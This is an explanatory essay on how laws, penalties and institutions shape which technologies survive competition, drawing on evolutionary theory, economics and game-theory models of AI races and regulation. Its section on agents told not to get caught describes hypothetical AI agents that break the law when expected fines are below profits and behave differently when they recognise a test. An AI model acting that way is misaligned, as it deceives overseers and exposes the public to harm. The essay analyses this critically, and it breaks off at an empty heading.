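# How Law and Institutions Shape Which Technologies Survive Competition

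## What it means for a technology to survive competition

Technological competition is the rivalry between different ways of doing the same job. Steamships displaced sailing ships on most trade routes, and digital cameras displaced film. In both cases users and investors moved from one design to another until the older one kept only a small part of its former market. Price and performance explain much of this. Laws explain some of it too, since governments ban certain products, license others and set standards that every seller has to meet. People disagree about how much such rules matter in the end. Some hold that people will adopt a useful technology whatever a legislature decides, while others hold that legislatures, courts and regulators do much to determine which technologies become common. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence, where governments are writing rules for systems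 that companies and armed forces are competing to build.

Both sides borrow from biology when they say that technologies "survive" and that competition "selects" them. The assumptions behind these words need some checking before anyone applies them to machines and software.

### The conditions for selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles and argued that a population evolves while all three hold. Individuals in the population differ (variation). Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential fitness). Fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Later writers often call this third principle retention.

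None of the listed conditions involves genes. Lewontin, a geneticist, noted that cultural inheritance would work as well as biological inheritance. He also left open why one variant outdoes another. The variants need not compete for scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, selection still occurs.

Web browsers meet the conditions of variation, retention and differences in fitness. Early browsers such as Mosaic, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer varied in speed and features. Browsers sometimes retained parts of earlier ones. Microsoft built the first Internet Explorer from licensed Mosaic code, and its present browser, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Browsers also differed in fitness. Internet Explorer 6 held about 90 per cent of the market at its peak in 2004, but Microsoft has since retired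 the whole Internet Explorer line, and by 2026 Chrome had about 69 per cent. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes browsers in these terms and argues that the same process will shape AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists selection by the people who deploy and use AI agents as one source of undesirable behaviour.

In what follows, the fitness of a technology means the rate at which people copy, adopt or fund one variant of it, compared with its rivals. Fitness in this sense is not a fixed property of the design. Lewontin's article describes an experiment with RNA molecules copying themselves in a test tube. When the researchers added a chemical that interferes with copying, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minute. If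 growth continues at those speeds, then after *t* minutes with the chemical present the ratio of mutant to ordinary RNA has grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/2.0 − *t*/4.1),

which comes to about 35 after twenty minutes and more than 40,000 after an hour. Without the chemical the ratio never moves. The chemical slowed both types, and it still decided which of them took over. A regulation that burdens every firm in an industry can work the same way, provided that it burdens some designs more than others.

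People can also introduce selective agents deliberately. Lewontin describes chemotherapy as lowering the relative fitness of cancer cells by adding something to their surroundings that works against dividing cells. The theory also covers a law written to make one technology less attractive.

Selection can also act at several levels at once, and in opposite directions. In one mould that Lewontin discusses, a defective particle crowds out the normal particles inside the cell, but a mould that carries only the defective kind dies. Technologies also face selection at several levels, since designs compete within a firm, firms within a market, and countries with one another. A feature may win customers for a product but bring lawsuits that ruin the company selling it. It is therefore often impossible to say which technology is fitter without specifying the level.

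### Markets, and what surrounds them

Economists took up the idea of selection because of a problem in their theory of firms. Textbooks assumed that owners choose whatever action brings the greatest profit, but under uncertainty no owner can know which action that is. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, dropped the assumption and found that much of economics still held, because profitable firms stay in business and loss-making firms disappear, whatever their owners intended or understood.

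Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might think their drivers had planned shrewdly. If the petrol supplies then move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no driver has changed route.

The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose that wages rise and every employer truthfully tells a survey that the rise has not changed how many people the firm employs. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour. Alchian listed taxes and government policy among the changes whose effects an economist could predict in this way. A law can therefore change the mix of technologies in use even if no manager consciously responds to it.

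The technology that survives need not be the best design available. A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, and Alchian compared this to a race that somebody wins even if all the runners loaf. Milton Friedman used a similar argument a few years later to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits, but Alchian was more cautious. The journal introduction *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* contrasts the two, noting that Alchian claimed only relatively superior outcomes. Luck also affects who survives. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company's or technology's long life is therefore weak evidence of merit unless we also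 know how many others started.

Alchian compares imitation, innovation and positive profits in the economy to heredity, mutation and natural selection. He also distinguishes the probability that someone tries a kind of action from the probability that it succeeds once tried. Law can affect either probability. A ban on research lowers the chance that a technology ever appears, while a tax or liability rule still lets people try it but makes it less likely to last.

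Profit is often a poor guide to which technologies survive. A new drug reaches patients only after a regulator approves it and doctors prescribe it, and the patient may pay only part of the price. Armed forces buy weapons without any consumer market. *In search of useful theory of innovation* (Nelson and Winter, 1977) supplied a broader term, "selection environment", which covers non-market parts such as regulators and professions as well as buyers and sellers. Here it means everything that determines which variants of a technology spread, including buyers, rivals, laws, regulators and norms.

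Malloy and Sinsheimer (2004), in *Innovation, Regulation and the Selection Environment*, applied the idea to dry cleaning in Southern California, a leading source of toxic emissions there. Cleaners had been slow to adopt non-polluting machines. Using surveys and interviews with cleaners, equipment vendors and regulators, they modelled what shaped a shop's choice of machine, including industry standards and how information travelled inside a firm. They concluded that direct regulation would probably spread the non-polluting machines more widely than economic incentives or information campaigns, and at lower social cost. Because this was a forecast for one trade in one region, it cannot establish which kind of rule works best in general. It does show why the surroundings matter, since a policy that looks efficient in theory may fail because of how a trade learns about and buys its equipment.

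### Designers can read the rules

Comparing economic competition to natural selection leaves out human intention, as the economist Edith Penrose objected in 1952. According to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, Penrose accepted that an analogy may brighten a dull explanation, but held that it can explain something only if the two processes have enough in common. She thought the deliberate pursuit of profit set firms apart from organisms. She also had a political worry that the analogy would surround the growth of firms with an "aura of 'naturalness' and even inevitability" and draw attention away from public policy. She cited John D. Rockefeller, who had called the growth of a large business merely a survival of the fittest.

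This objection is partly unfair to Alchian, who wrote that people do act with foresight and that he had set it aside only to see what selection could do alone. Penrose later softened her view and praised evolutionary work in economics. But her objection still holds for law. Unlike bacteria exposed to an antibiotic, a company can read a bill months before it takes effect, and may redesign its product, move abroad, lobby for an amendment or drop the project.

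This makes the influence of law hard to measure. A rule that everyone anticipates and obeys produces no fines or court cases, so a powerful law can appear to have little effect when judged by the number of penalties. Foresight can also weaken a law, because a firm that expects a rule has time to plan a way around it. Unlike bacteria, firms can sometimes change the conditions under which they compete. Microsoft, for example, gave Internet Explorer an advantage by shipping it with Windows, which most computer buyers were going to get anyway.

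### Four meanings of "survive"

People who disagree about whether a ban "worked" often mean different things by survival. A technology can survive as knowledge, when someone still knows how to make it or could learn from documents. It can survive as a working prototype, with at least one functioning example in a laboratory, an arsenal or a hobbyist's garage. It can also survive as a niche product with a small but steady group of users, or as the dominant design, which most makers and buyers treat as standard.

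Browsers have survived to different degrees, so whether Internet Explorer "survived" depends on what counts as survival. Mosaic's source code still circulates, and enthusiasts have run it on modern machines. Internet Explorer remains in a niche, as a compatibility mode within Edge for company websites that nobody has rewritten. Chrome's underlying technology is the dominant design.

The household light bulb shows how a ban can succeed in one sense and fail in another. Between 2009 and 2012 the European Union phased out the sale of ordinary incandescent bulbs for home lighting because they turn most of their electricity into heat. They ceased to be the standard bulb but did not disappear. The rules exempted special-purpose lamps, such as those inside ovens, and a German seller even marketed ordinary bulbs as small heaters until the authorities intervened. Any school physics book still explains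 how to make one. The ban failed if it was meant to eliminate incandescent bulbs, but these exceptions hardly matter if it was meant to save electricity, because the savings depend on which bulbs most homes use. The ban doesn't deserve all the credit for those savings, since cheap LED lamps would have displaced many of the old bulbs anyway.

For some technologies, the less visible kinds of survival matter most. One working example of a sufficiently dangerous weapon may be enough to do the harm that a ban was meant to prevent. Technologies that survive on a smaller scale also tend to be harder to suppress. A dominant product needs factories, shops and advertising, which inspectors can find, but a design may survive on a single memory stick.

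### Law on paper, enforced law and other institutions

A statute sets out what people must or must not do, but its effect on competitors depends on whether anyone checks and what happens to those who disobey. A law's enforcement reach is the share of competitors and activities that an authority can actually penalize. Severity doesn't determine reach, and even a severe law may have almost none.

A rule can remain in force without being followed, so its text alone doesn't show how much it influenced competition. To settle a European competition case, Microsoft agreed to show Windows users a screen offering them a choice of rival browsers. The screen appeared in March 2010, and the obligation ran until December 2014. But for about fourteen months in 2011 and 2012, an updated version of Windows omitted the screen, and some 15 million users never saw it. Microsoft blamed a technical error, and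 the European Commission fined it €561 million in 2013. The screen's effect is hard to isolate even for the periods when it worked, because Chrome was also gaining users in countries without it.

Enforcement was fairly easy in that case because the Commission had only one company to watch and anyone could see the breach on screen. A rule about what people may run on their own computers is much harder to enforce. Partial enforcement can also favour the wrong competitors. Hendrycks imagines some companies instructing their AI agents not to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. Where few offenders are caught, the second group has a financial advantage.

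Law is only one kind of institution, a term that covers any lasting set of rules or norms with some means of upholding them. A medical profession that strikes off its members is an institution, and so is a treaty with inspectors. The organisation that publishes technical standards for the web cannot fine anyone, but Internet Explorer lost users partly because it displayed more and more websites badly as they adopted newer standards. This range of institutions makes it harder to tell why a technology faded after a ban. The cause may be the statute, an earlier professional taboo, or a cheaper substitute that happened to arrive in the same decade.

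### The two theses

The first thesis to be tested is that selection proceeds regardless of legality. If a technology offers a large enough advantage in money or power, somebody will build it, rivals will have to follow, and a law can at most change when and where this happens. This thesis is close to technological determinism, the view that physical limits and competition shape the course of technology more than deliberate choice does. The second thesis is that legality helps determine which technologies survive. Penalties, permits and standards change which variants are worth building, much as the chemical in the test tube changed which RNA took over.

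As stated, the second thesis cannot be false, because the selection environment includes laws by definition, and an opponent could fairly call it empty. Researchers can, however, test how much law matters relative to the other forces at work. If it matters little, countries with different rules should end up using much the same technologies, and a banned design should return in much the same form once the ban lapses or someone finds a way around it. If it matters considerably, differences between countries should last, and they should follow enforcement more closely than the wording of statutes. The answer may differ by technology and by sense of survival, since a law that cannot erase a piece of knowledge may still decide what most people use.

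## How a legal penalty changes who wins

Suppose two kinds of firm sell the same product, but one follows a safety rule and the other saves money by ignoring it. Whether the rule changes which kind takes over the market depends on how much violators gain, how often the authorities catch them, and how much each penalty costs them. A short calculation using these quantities shows why some penalties that sound large would not change the outcome.

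### The break-even point

Let compliant firms grow by a factor *g* each year, so that *g* = 1.10 means growth of 10 per cent. Violators grow by a larger factor *h* before any penalty. Each year a violator has a probability *p* of receiving a penalty that removes a fraction *L* of its business. The product *pL* is the expected sanction, the share of its business that a violator loses to penalties in an average year. Violators as a group then grow by *h*(1 − *pL*), and they gain market share when

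*h*(1 − *pL*) > *g*, or equivalently *pL* < 1 − *g*/*h*.

If *g* = 1.10 and *h* = 1.20, the break-even value of *pL* is 1 − 1.10/1.20, or about 0.083. Violators stay ahead if penalties take away less than 8.3 per cent of their business in an average year.

Suppose a penalty halves a firm's business (*L* = 0.5). If the authorities penalise 5 per cent of violators a year, violators grow by a factor of 1.20 × 0.975 = 1.17, which is more than 1.10, so their market share rises. If the authorities penalise 20 per cent, violators grow by a factor of only 1.20 × 0.90 = 1.08. They still grow, but their market share falls because 1.08 is less than 1.10.

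The shift is slow in both cases. If the two groups start equal in size, violators hold about 77 per cent of the market after twenty years at the lower detection rate and about 41 per cent at the higher one. A law can therefore reverse the direction of competition and still leave many violators in business for decades.

With the same growth rates, different penalties need very different levels of enforcement:

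| Penalty | Fraction lost (*L*) | Share of violators the authorities must penalise each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine of 3% of turnover | 0.03 | Even 100% is too few |
| Exclusion from a market with a quarter of the firm's sales | 0.25 | More than 33% |
| Loss of half the business | 0.50 | More than 17% |
| Exclusion from the firm's only market | 1.00 | More than 8.3% |

A fine capped at 3 per cent of turnover, the ceiling that the EU AI Act sets for large providers of general-purpose models, is far too small to put compliant firms ahead in this example. If turnover measures a firm's size, a violator that pays the full fine every year still grows by a factor of 1.20 × 0.97, or about 1.16. The result could change if an authority could impose the maximum fine three times in a year, which would take almost 9 per cent of turnover, just enough to put compliant firms ahead. It could also change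 if the violator pays for its expansion out of profit, because the fine takes a larger share of profit than of turnover. With a profit margin of 10 per cent, the firm would lose 30 per cent of the year's profit.

Excluding a firm from a market can reach the break-even because *L* then equals the share of the firm's business in that market. A large market therefore has more power over firms than a small market does. A country that accounts for 5 per cent of a firm's sales could expel every violator and still not reach the break-even here.

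A larger advantage from breaking the rule requires a larger sanction to offset it. If violators' growth factor were twice that of compliant firms (2.20 against 1.10), the break-even would rise to 0.5. It never reaches 1, so certain and complete exclusion would outweigh any commercial advantage if the authority could enforce it in every market where the firm sells.

### What the calculation leaves out

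The formula gives the average result for a large number of firms, which can mislead when there are only a few. Suppose the penalty is total exclusion and 5 per cent of violators suffer it each year. Violators then grow by a factor of 1.14 a year on average, faster than compliant firms, because the survivors' gains outweigh the losses of those that disappear. But any single violator has only a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty years, and an industry with three violators has about a one in four chance of losing all of them by then. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so luck in who gets caught could matter as much as the average. Rare but ruinous penalties may also deter owners who would accept the same average loss spread over many small penalties.

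The formula also leaves out conscience. Many managers obey rules without working out whether doing so is profitable, and some would obey even if nobody checked. But if obedience slows their firms' growth, those firms will still lose market share through the process Alchian described.

Customers can also impose a penalty. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) describes simulated populations of AI developers and users in which the only penalty is a loss of reputation after media coverage. This was sometimes enough to make safe development spread, but not when the coverage was too unreliable, or when following the news or making products safe cost too much.

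The quantity *p* is hard to estimate because firms work to lower it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) lists several ways they do this: they reduce their formal exposure to a rule without reducing the harm, move functions to another organisation or country, pass risks on to their users, or switch to similar practices that are harder to see. If a regulator uses last year's detection rate to calculate the necessary fine, firms may therefore respond to the higher fine by hiding violations better.

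### Agents told not to get caught

Hendrycks applies similar reasoning to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a company with little supervision. In his hypothetical scenario mentioned earlier, the looser instruction not to get caught also lets an agent risk getting caught "if the fines do not exceed the profits". He argues that agents given this instruction will generally outperform those told never to break the law, because they have more options. They may obey the law nearly all the time, but they can break it when doing so is safe and profitable.

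This fits the break-even condition, but one difference makes Hendrycks's case stronger. The violators in the worked example break the rule every year whatever the odds, while his agents break it only when they gain by it. They comply when *h*(1 − *pL*) is below *g*, which leaves them doing as well as everyone else, and break the rule when it is above *g*, which leaves them doing better. If they judge the odds correctly, they never fall behind law-abiding agents, however strict the enforcement. Strict enforcement would still prevent most violations, but it would leave in place agents that are ready to commit them as soon as enforcement weakens.

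According to Hendrycks, societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without eliminating either, because some people show what he calls "smart restraint". They behave well when they might be punished and selfishly when they can avoid it. He also cites Volkswagen, which installed software that changed how its engines ran during US emissions tests, so its cars passed but polluted more on the road. He thinks an AI agent that can recognise a test might behave similarly.

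The argument depends on agents estimating the odds of detection accurately. Suppose that an agent would lose half its business if caught, and that it puts the detection rate at 5 per cent when it is really 20 per cent. It expects growth of 1.17 from breaking the rule but gets 1.08, less than the 1.10 available from obeying. An agent that never breaks the law cannot make this mistake. Law-abiding agents could also do better if outsiders could find out which instruction an agent was following. An insurer might then refuse to cover agents willing to break the law, or a licensing authority might refuse to approve them, before any violation occurred.

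The company that uses the agent pays the fine, so the fine makes that kind of agent less common only if companies stop using it. Hendrycks has no data on any of this, so his claim is best read as a prediction about markets where detection is poor or fines are small.

Hendrycks still wants governments to regulate AI, much as they regulate aviation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new aircraft design before it enters service, and Hendrycks notes that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent over twenty years. Better technology and training probably account for part of that fall, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of approval. But advance approval does well on the break-even test. An airline can hardly hide an unapproved airliner, and a manufacturer can't sell the aircraft without approval, so *p* and *L* are both close to 1. Hendrycks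 adds that aviation rules came after fatal accidents, and that governments should write AI rules before such accidents happen.

He also calls for international agreements, citing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and urges companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale "to extinguish competitive pressures". Such cooperation would narrow the gap between *h* and *g*. If it cut violators' growth from 1.20 to 1.12, the break-even would fall to about 0.018. Even a 3 per cent fine would then be enough if the authorities imposed it on two-thirds of violators each year.

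### Sanctions in a simulated race

The worked example assumes how fast each kind of firm grows. In evolutionary game theory, researchers instead calculate each competitor's success from how their choices affect one another. They give each player in a population a strategy and calculate what it earns against the others. Players tend to copy those who earn more, and the researchers see which strategies become common.

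The results of the models described below follow from assumed payoffs, and none of the models is based on observations of real AI companies. The computer scientist The Anh Han co-wrote most of the papers that present them, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, cite the lack of clear data on the effects of AI regulation as a reason to model it. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, still list how AI development and regulation evolve together as a topic for future research.

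Several of the models start from a race between two development teams, which *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) sets out in detail. A safe team needs a fixed number of rounds to finish and pays a cost in each. An unsafe team avoids the cost and moves *s* times as fast. The teams share a small benefit in every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which they split if they tie. An unsafe team also runs a risk *r* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

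When the finish is close, the prize outweighs everything else, and two thresholds follow. If both teams are safe, each gets half the prize. If both are unsafe, each still gets half, but *s* times sooner, and keeps it with probability 1 − *r*. So if 1 > *s*(1 − *r*), or equivalently *r* > 1 − 1/*s*, teams do better on average when everyone is safe.

A safe team wins half a prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team wins a whole prize against a safe opponent and half a prize against an unsafe one, so its total across the two cases is three times as large, and it wins *s* times sooner. Teams will therefore copy safe behaviour only when 1 > 3*s*(1 − *r*), which means *r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

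If an unsafe team moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, the thresholds for the risk of disaster are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, teams learn to be safe without any regulation. Between 0.33 and 0.78, they would all do better if they were safe, but they end up unsafe, so regulation can improve the outcome. Below 0.33, unsafe development gives the teams a higher average payoff, so making them slow down leaves them worse off. These payoffs cover only the teams in the race, and a risk that benefits them may be unacceptable to everyone else.

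The model includes a simple form of enforcement in which an unsafe team may be caught and lose its benefit for that round. This has little effect in a short race. In one example, the chance of detection is 50 per cent in every round, yet unsafe teams still take over when the risk of disaster is 0.6. This happens because the penalty, *L*, is tiny compared with the prize. The benefit in each round is only 4, while the prize is 10,000. An unsafe team finishes the 100-round race in about 67 rounds, so even if it were caught every round, it would lose at most about 270, less than 3 per cent of the prize. Detection matters much more in a long race, where the income from each round outweighs a distant prize. More competitors make a short race harder to regulate, because a single unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones.

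*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which competitors can punish one another. A punishing team always works safely, and when it sees a rival cutting corners, it slows the rival down but also loses some speed itself. In practice, this could mean reporting the rival to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. In the middle range of risk, punishment made unsafe behaviour less common, even when the punisher lost as much speed as its rival. Losing speed hurts a team far more than losing one round's income, because it threatens the team's chance of winning the prize.

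When the risk was low, the same punishment did harm if it was easy to impose and effective, because it suppressed fast development that would have left the teams better off. The paper calls this over-regulation. Rewards, in which safe teams helped one another move faster, avoided this problem but usually reduced unsafe behaviour less when the risk was in the middle range. The paper therefore recommends strong sanctions where regulators know early on that a technology is dangerous, as with new aircraft and medical products. It favours rewards where the risk is still unknown.

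*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines a penalty intended to work even when nobody knows the risk. In its model, two teams can promise to work safely before they start racing, and only a team that breaks its promise faces a penalty. At low risk, most teams declined to promise and developed fast. In much of the middle range of risk, the most successful teams promised, kept their word if the rival had also promised, and punished rivals that broke their promise. If the rival refused to promise, these teams worked unsafely too, so refusing no longer brought an easy win over a cautious opponent. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the penalties.

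Weak punishment allowed some teams to make promises and then break them. The scheme also requires cautious teams to drop their precautions when a rival refuses to cooperate, which is hard to recommend for a technology whose dangers nobody has measured.

### Regulators who may not enforce

These race models all assume that somebody is willing to punish. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) treats regulators as players with their own interests. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. Users benefit from a safe system, while an unsafe one benefits them less or harms them. Developers earn money when users adopt their system, pay a cost *c* to make it safe, and lose an amount *u* if a regulator punishes them. Regulators receive funding when users adopt AI, but have to pay for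 enforcement.

If *x* is the share of users who trust AI and *z* the share of regulators who enforce the rules, safe development pays when

*u* × *x* × *z* > *c*.

This is another break-even condition, where *u* is the size of the loss and *xz* is the chance of incurring it. In the paper's main examples, *u* is 1.5 and *c* is 0.5, so *xz* has to exceed one-third. That means more than a third of regulators must enforce the rules if every user trusts AI, and more than two-thirds must if only half of users do.

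The penalty fails because regulators stop enforcing it. Enforcement costs them money, and they receive the same funding without it, so those who do nothing always end up with more. Other regulators copy them until none enforce (*z* = 0). Raising the penalty on developers doesn't help, because regulators gain nothing from imposing a larger one.

Rewarding regulators for each violator they catch helps only partly. In some simulations it produced a cycle in which enforcement made developers comply, regulators stopped enforcing because they had nobody left to catch, and unsafe development returned. A more stable solution was to publish regulators' reputations, so that users could adopt AI only where regulators did their job. Idle regulators then lost their funding. With an enforcement cost of 0.5 and funding of 4, this could lead to widespread trust, safe development and active regulators. With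 a cost of 5, more than the funding, publishing reputations wasn't enough. Alalawi and colleagues conclude that governments should invest in their own ability to test AI, since testing advanced systems takes expensive hardware and scarce experts. Their model doesn't allow firms to move abroad or users to choose between competing systems.

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the same game. Copies of either GPT-4o or Mistral Large played the user, developer and regulator. The models were less trusting and less cooperative than the theory predicted. Making trust depend on the regulator's reputation tended to make developers and regulators behave worse, the reverse of what Alalawi and colleagues had found. GPT-4o was also generally more optimistic than Mistral Large. Two language models' responses to a description of payoffs are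 weak evidence about companies and governments, but the mismatch with the theory shows how much the theoretical result depends on players reacting to incentives as assumed.

Users also need a way to learn which regulators and developers to trust. Balabanova and colleagues added commentators to their model, such as journalists, who either pay to investigate or offer an uninformed opinion. Correct advice improves their reputation and mistakes damage it. If commentators investigate developers and users follow their advice, users in effect exclude unsafe developers from the market by buying nothing from them. Developing safely is then profitable whenever the sales are worth more than safety costs, even without a regulator. This works only if good investigation costs commentators little enough, or rewards them enough, that they keep doing it.

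Users can do some of the checking themselves. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal repeatedly with the same AI developer and bear a small cost each time they check its behaviour. Some users always adopt the system and some never do. Others start by checking every time, and some of these check less often once they have seen enough good or bad behaviour. Developers either pay for safety or risk a legal penalty. The model settled into one of three states, in which AI was unsafe and avoided, unsafe and widely used, or safe and widely used. AI became safe and widely used only when the penalty exceeded the cost of safety and the cost of checking was low enough for users to check at least occasionally.

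The payoffs suggest why complete trust is dangerous. When every developer is safe, users who never check save money, so other users copy them. Once users stop checking, only the legal penalty gives developers a reason to stay safe.

The mix of strategies a population starts with may not affect which one wins. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) simulates AI companies, users and government regulators from 64 different starting mixes. Every simulation ended in non-cooperation when rewards and penalties were weak. The populations reached a stable state sooner when the incentives were strong.

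*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a community whose members choose between an AI system that seeks their approval and a more cautious one that weighs the harm to others and sometimes refuses requests. Members tell one another how things turned out, and a shared record of harm builds up. Under certain assumptions about how readily people learn from others' experience, people drift back to the approval-seeking system if adoption of the cautious one is below a critical level, but above that level the cautious system almost certainly takes over permanently. This permanence does damage if the system's idea of harm differs from the community's. The model doesn't include legal penalties, but a temporary law that pushed adoption past the critical level could have an effect that outlasts its repeal.

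## The argument that competition prevails whatever the law says

A penalty can offset any commercial advantage if it is large enough and reaches every competitor. Many people doubt that governments could impose such a penalty on a sufficiently important technology. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the fullest recent case for this doubt. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, and they argue that people can put barriers in its way by banning some technologies and promoting others, but the water will still reach the valley floor.

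Their essay contains a bold claim and a narrower one. The bold claim is that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and the same way, whatever anyone chooses. The narrower claim covers only technologies that offer quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, and holds that efforts to prevent these will fail. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a long reply from the co-founder of another AI company, treats the narrower claim as a retreat. It is also much easier to defend, and if true it would still defeat most proposals to ban a powerful technology. In its strongest form it has four premises:

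1. Once the prerequisites for a technology exist, several people find it independently, so one inventor's refusal makes little difference.
2. Some technologies give their adopters a large and quick advantage that no substitute provides.
3. No authority can impose a sufficient cost on every competitor able to adopt such a technology.
4. Competitors who abstain lose ground until they adopt the technology too or cease to matter.

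It follows that a prohibition can delay such a technology but cannot prevent it.

Barnett and colleagues argue for the first two premises directly. They support the third mainly with historical cases, such as the smuggling of British machine designs abroad and the spread of encryption software despite US controls. For the fourth, they predict that any nation rejecting AI would quickly fall far behind.

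### Inventions that several people make at once

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it. Smelters still use this method. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of an invention still in progress, for an almost identical design. The patent office recorded Bell's papers as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. Barnett and colleagues add a recent case. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

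The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples". In 1961 he argued that independent discovery is "the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one", and that discoveries made only once are what need explaining. He had more than 260 examples. The independence of some famous ones is disputed. The journalist Seth Shulman, for instance, has argued that Bell took a key idea from Gray's caveat.

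A bigger difficulty is that a list of multiples doesn't show what share of all discoveries they make up. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists prove that several people can have the same idea, but not that they usually do. Clancy collected studies that try to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. If the respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the risk per project was about 2.5 per cent. Structural biologists deposit almost every protein structure they solve in one database, often before publication, and the rate of independent discovery there was 2.9 per cent between 1999 and 2017. Formal disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first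 affected only about 0.02 per cent of successful applications.

Clancy then asks what would happen if the first discoverer gave up. If other people have a chance *q* of making the discovery in any year, the chance that nobody makes it within twenty years is

(1 − *q*)^20.

With *q* at 2 to 3 per cent, between 54 and 67 per cent of abandoned ideas would stay undiscovered for two decades. With *q* at 10 per cent, only 12 per cent would.

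The higher figure may be nearer the truth for important ideas, because they attract more people. In the main protein data that Clancy describes, the most popular group of related proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* covers about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970, taken from a Wikipedia list of inventions that had profound and lasting effects. For 105 of them, other people had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt. For 72, or 38 per cent, more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. Merton's "dominant pattern" therefore holds only on the looser count. Both counts depend on Potter's judgement of which efforts were independent. Thomas Hancock, for example, worked out how to vulcanise rubber only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But would-be inventors usually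 stop when they hear that someone else has succeeded, so the record leaves out many people who would have succeeded a little later.

Periods when scientists were cut off from each other provide another test. After the First World War broke out, the share of citations going to work from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and the two sides' research subjects grew further apart each year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialities during the Cold War. Around 1990, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on one problem for twenty years, found that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on problems of that kind. Clancy concludes that the broad structure of human knowledge is robust but that its details are not.

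A robust trunk is enough for the narrower claim. But none of this evidence comes from inventors whom a law was trying to stop. Bell and Gray both stood to gain a patent. Their race shows that the telephone did not depend on one man, but it could still have depended on the rules both men worked under. A ban affects all potential inventors at once. If it cut their combined chance of success from 10 per cent a year to 2 per cent, the chance of twenty years without the invention would rise from 12 to 67 per cent.

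### Civilisations that developed apart

Barnett and colleagues also compare whole societies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities on grids around public squares, wove and dyed cotton, used money, and paid taxes to a bureaucracy under a monarch. Barnett and colleagues list metallurgy, writing and the wheel among the technologies that distant civilisations developed independently, and infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

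The wheel is an awkward example for determinists. Drago notes that Mesoamericans made wheeled toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels, even though the Maya built raised roads, one more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull a cart. Drago replies that people can push handcarts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods on their backs rather than to pull carts. A determinist could answer that pack animals do better than carts on steep mountain paths, so the Incas may have chosen the efficient method, but this answer is weaker for the Maya, whose roads were flat.

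Drago's other examples are technologies that people had and then lost. Greek craftsmen built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders stopped making Roman concrete for many centuries.

One could reply that the wheel, the state and durable concrete are now almost everywhere, so the isolated societies were just late. Drago objects that the spread of a technology is different from its invention. Mexico City has cars because Europeans brought wheeled transport across the Atlantic, not because Mesoamericans reinvented it. The later spread of the wheel is therefore weak evidence for the first premise, though it may support the fourth, since the people who brought the wheel had also conquered the country.

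The comparison also leaves out the differences between the two societies. The Spanish had ocean-going ships, steel and guns, and the Aztecs did not. The societies had much in common, yet they differed in the technologies that mattered most when they met. That is hard to reconcile with the bold claim that everyone develops the same things in the same order. It does not affect the narrower claim, which requires only that somebody develops the decisive technology.

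### Advantages that nothing else provides

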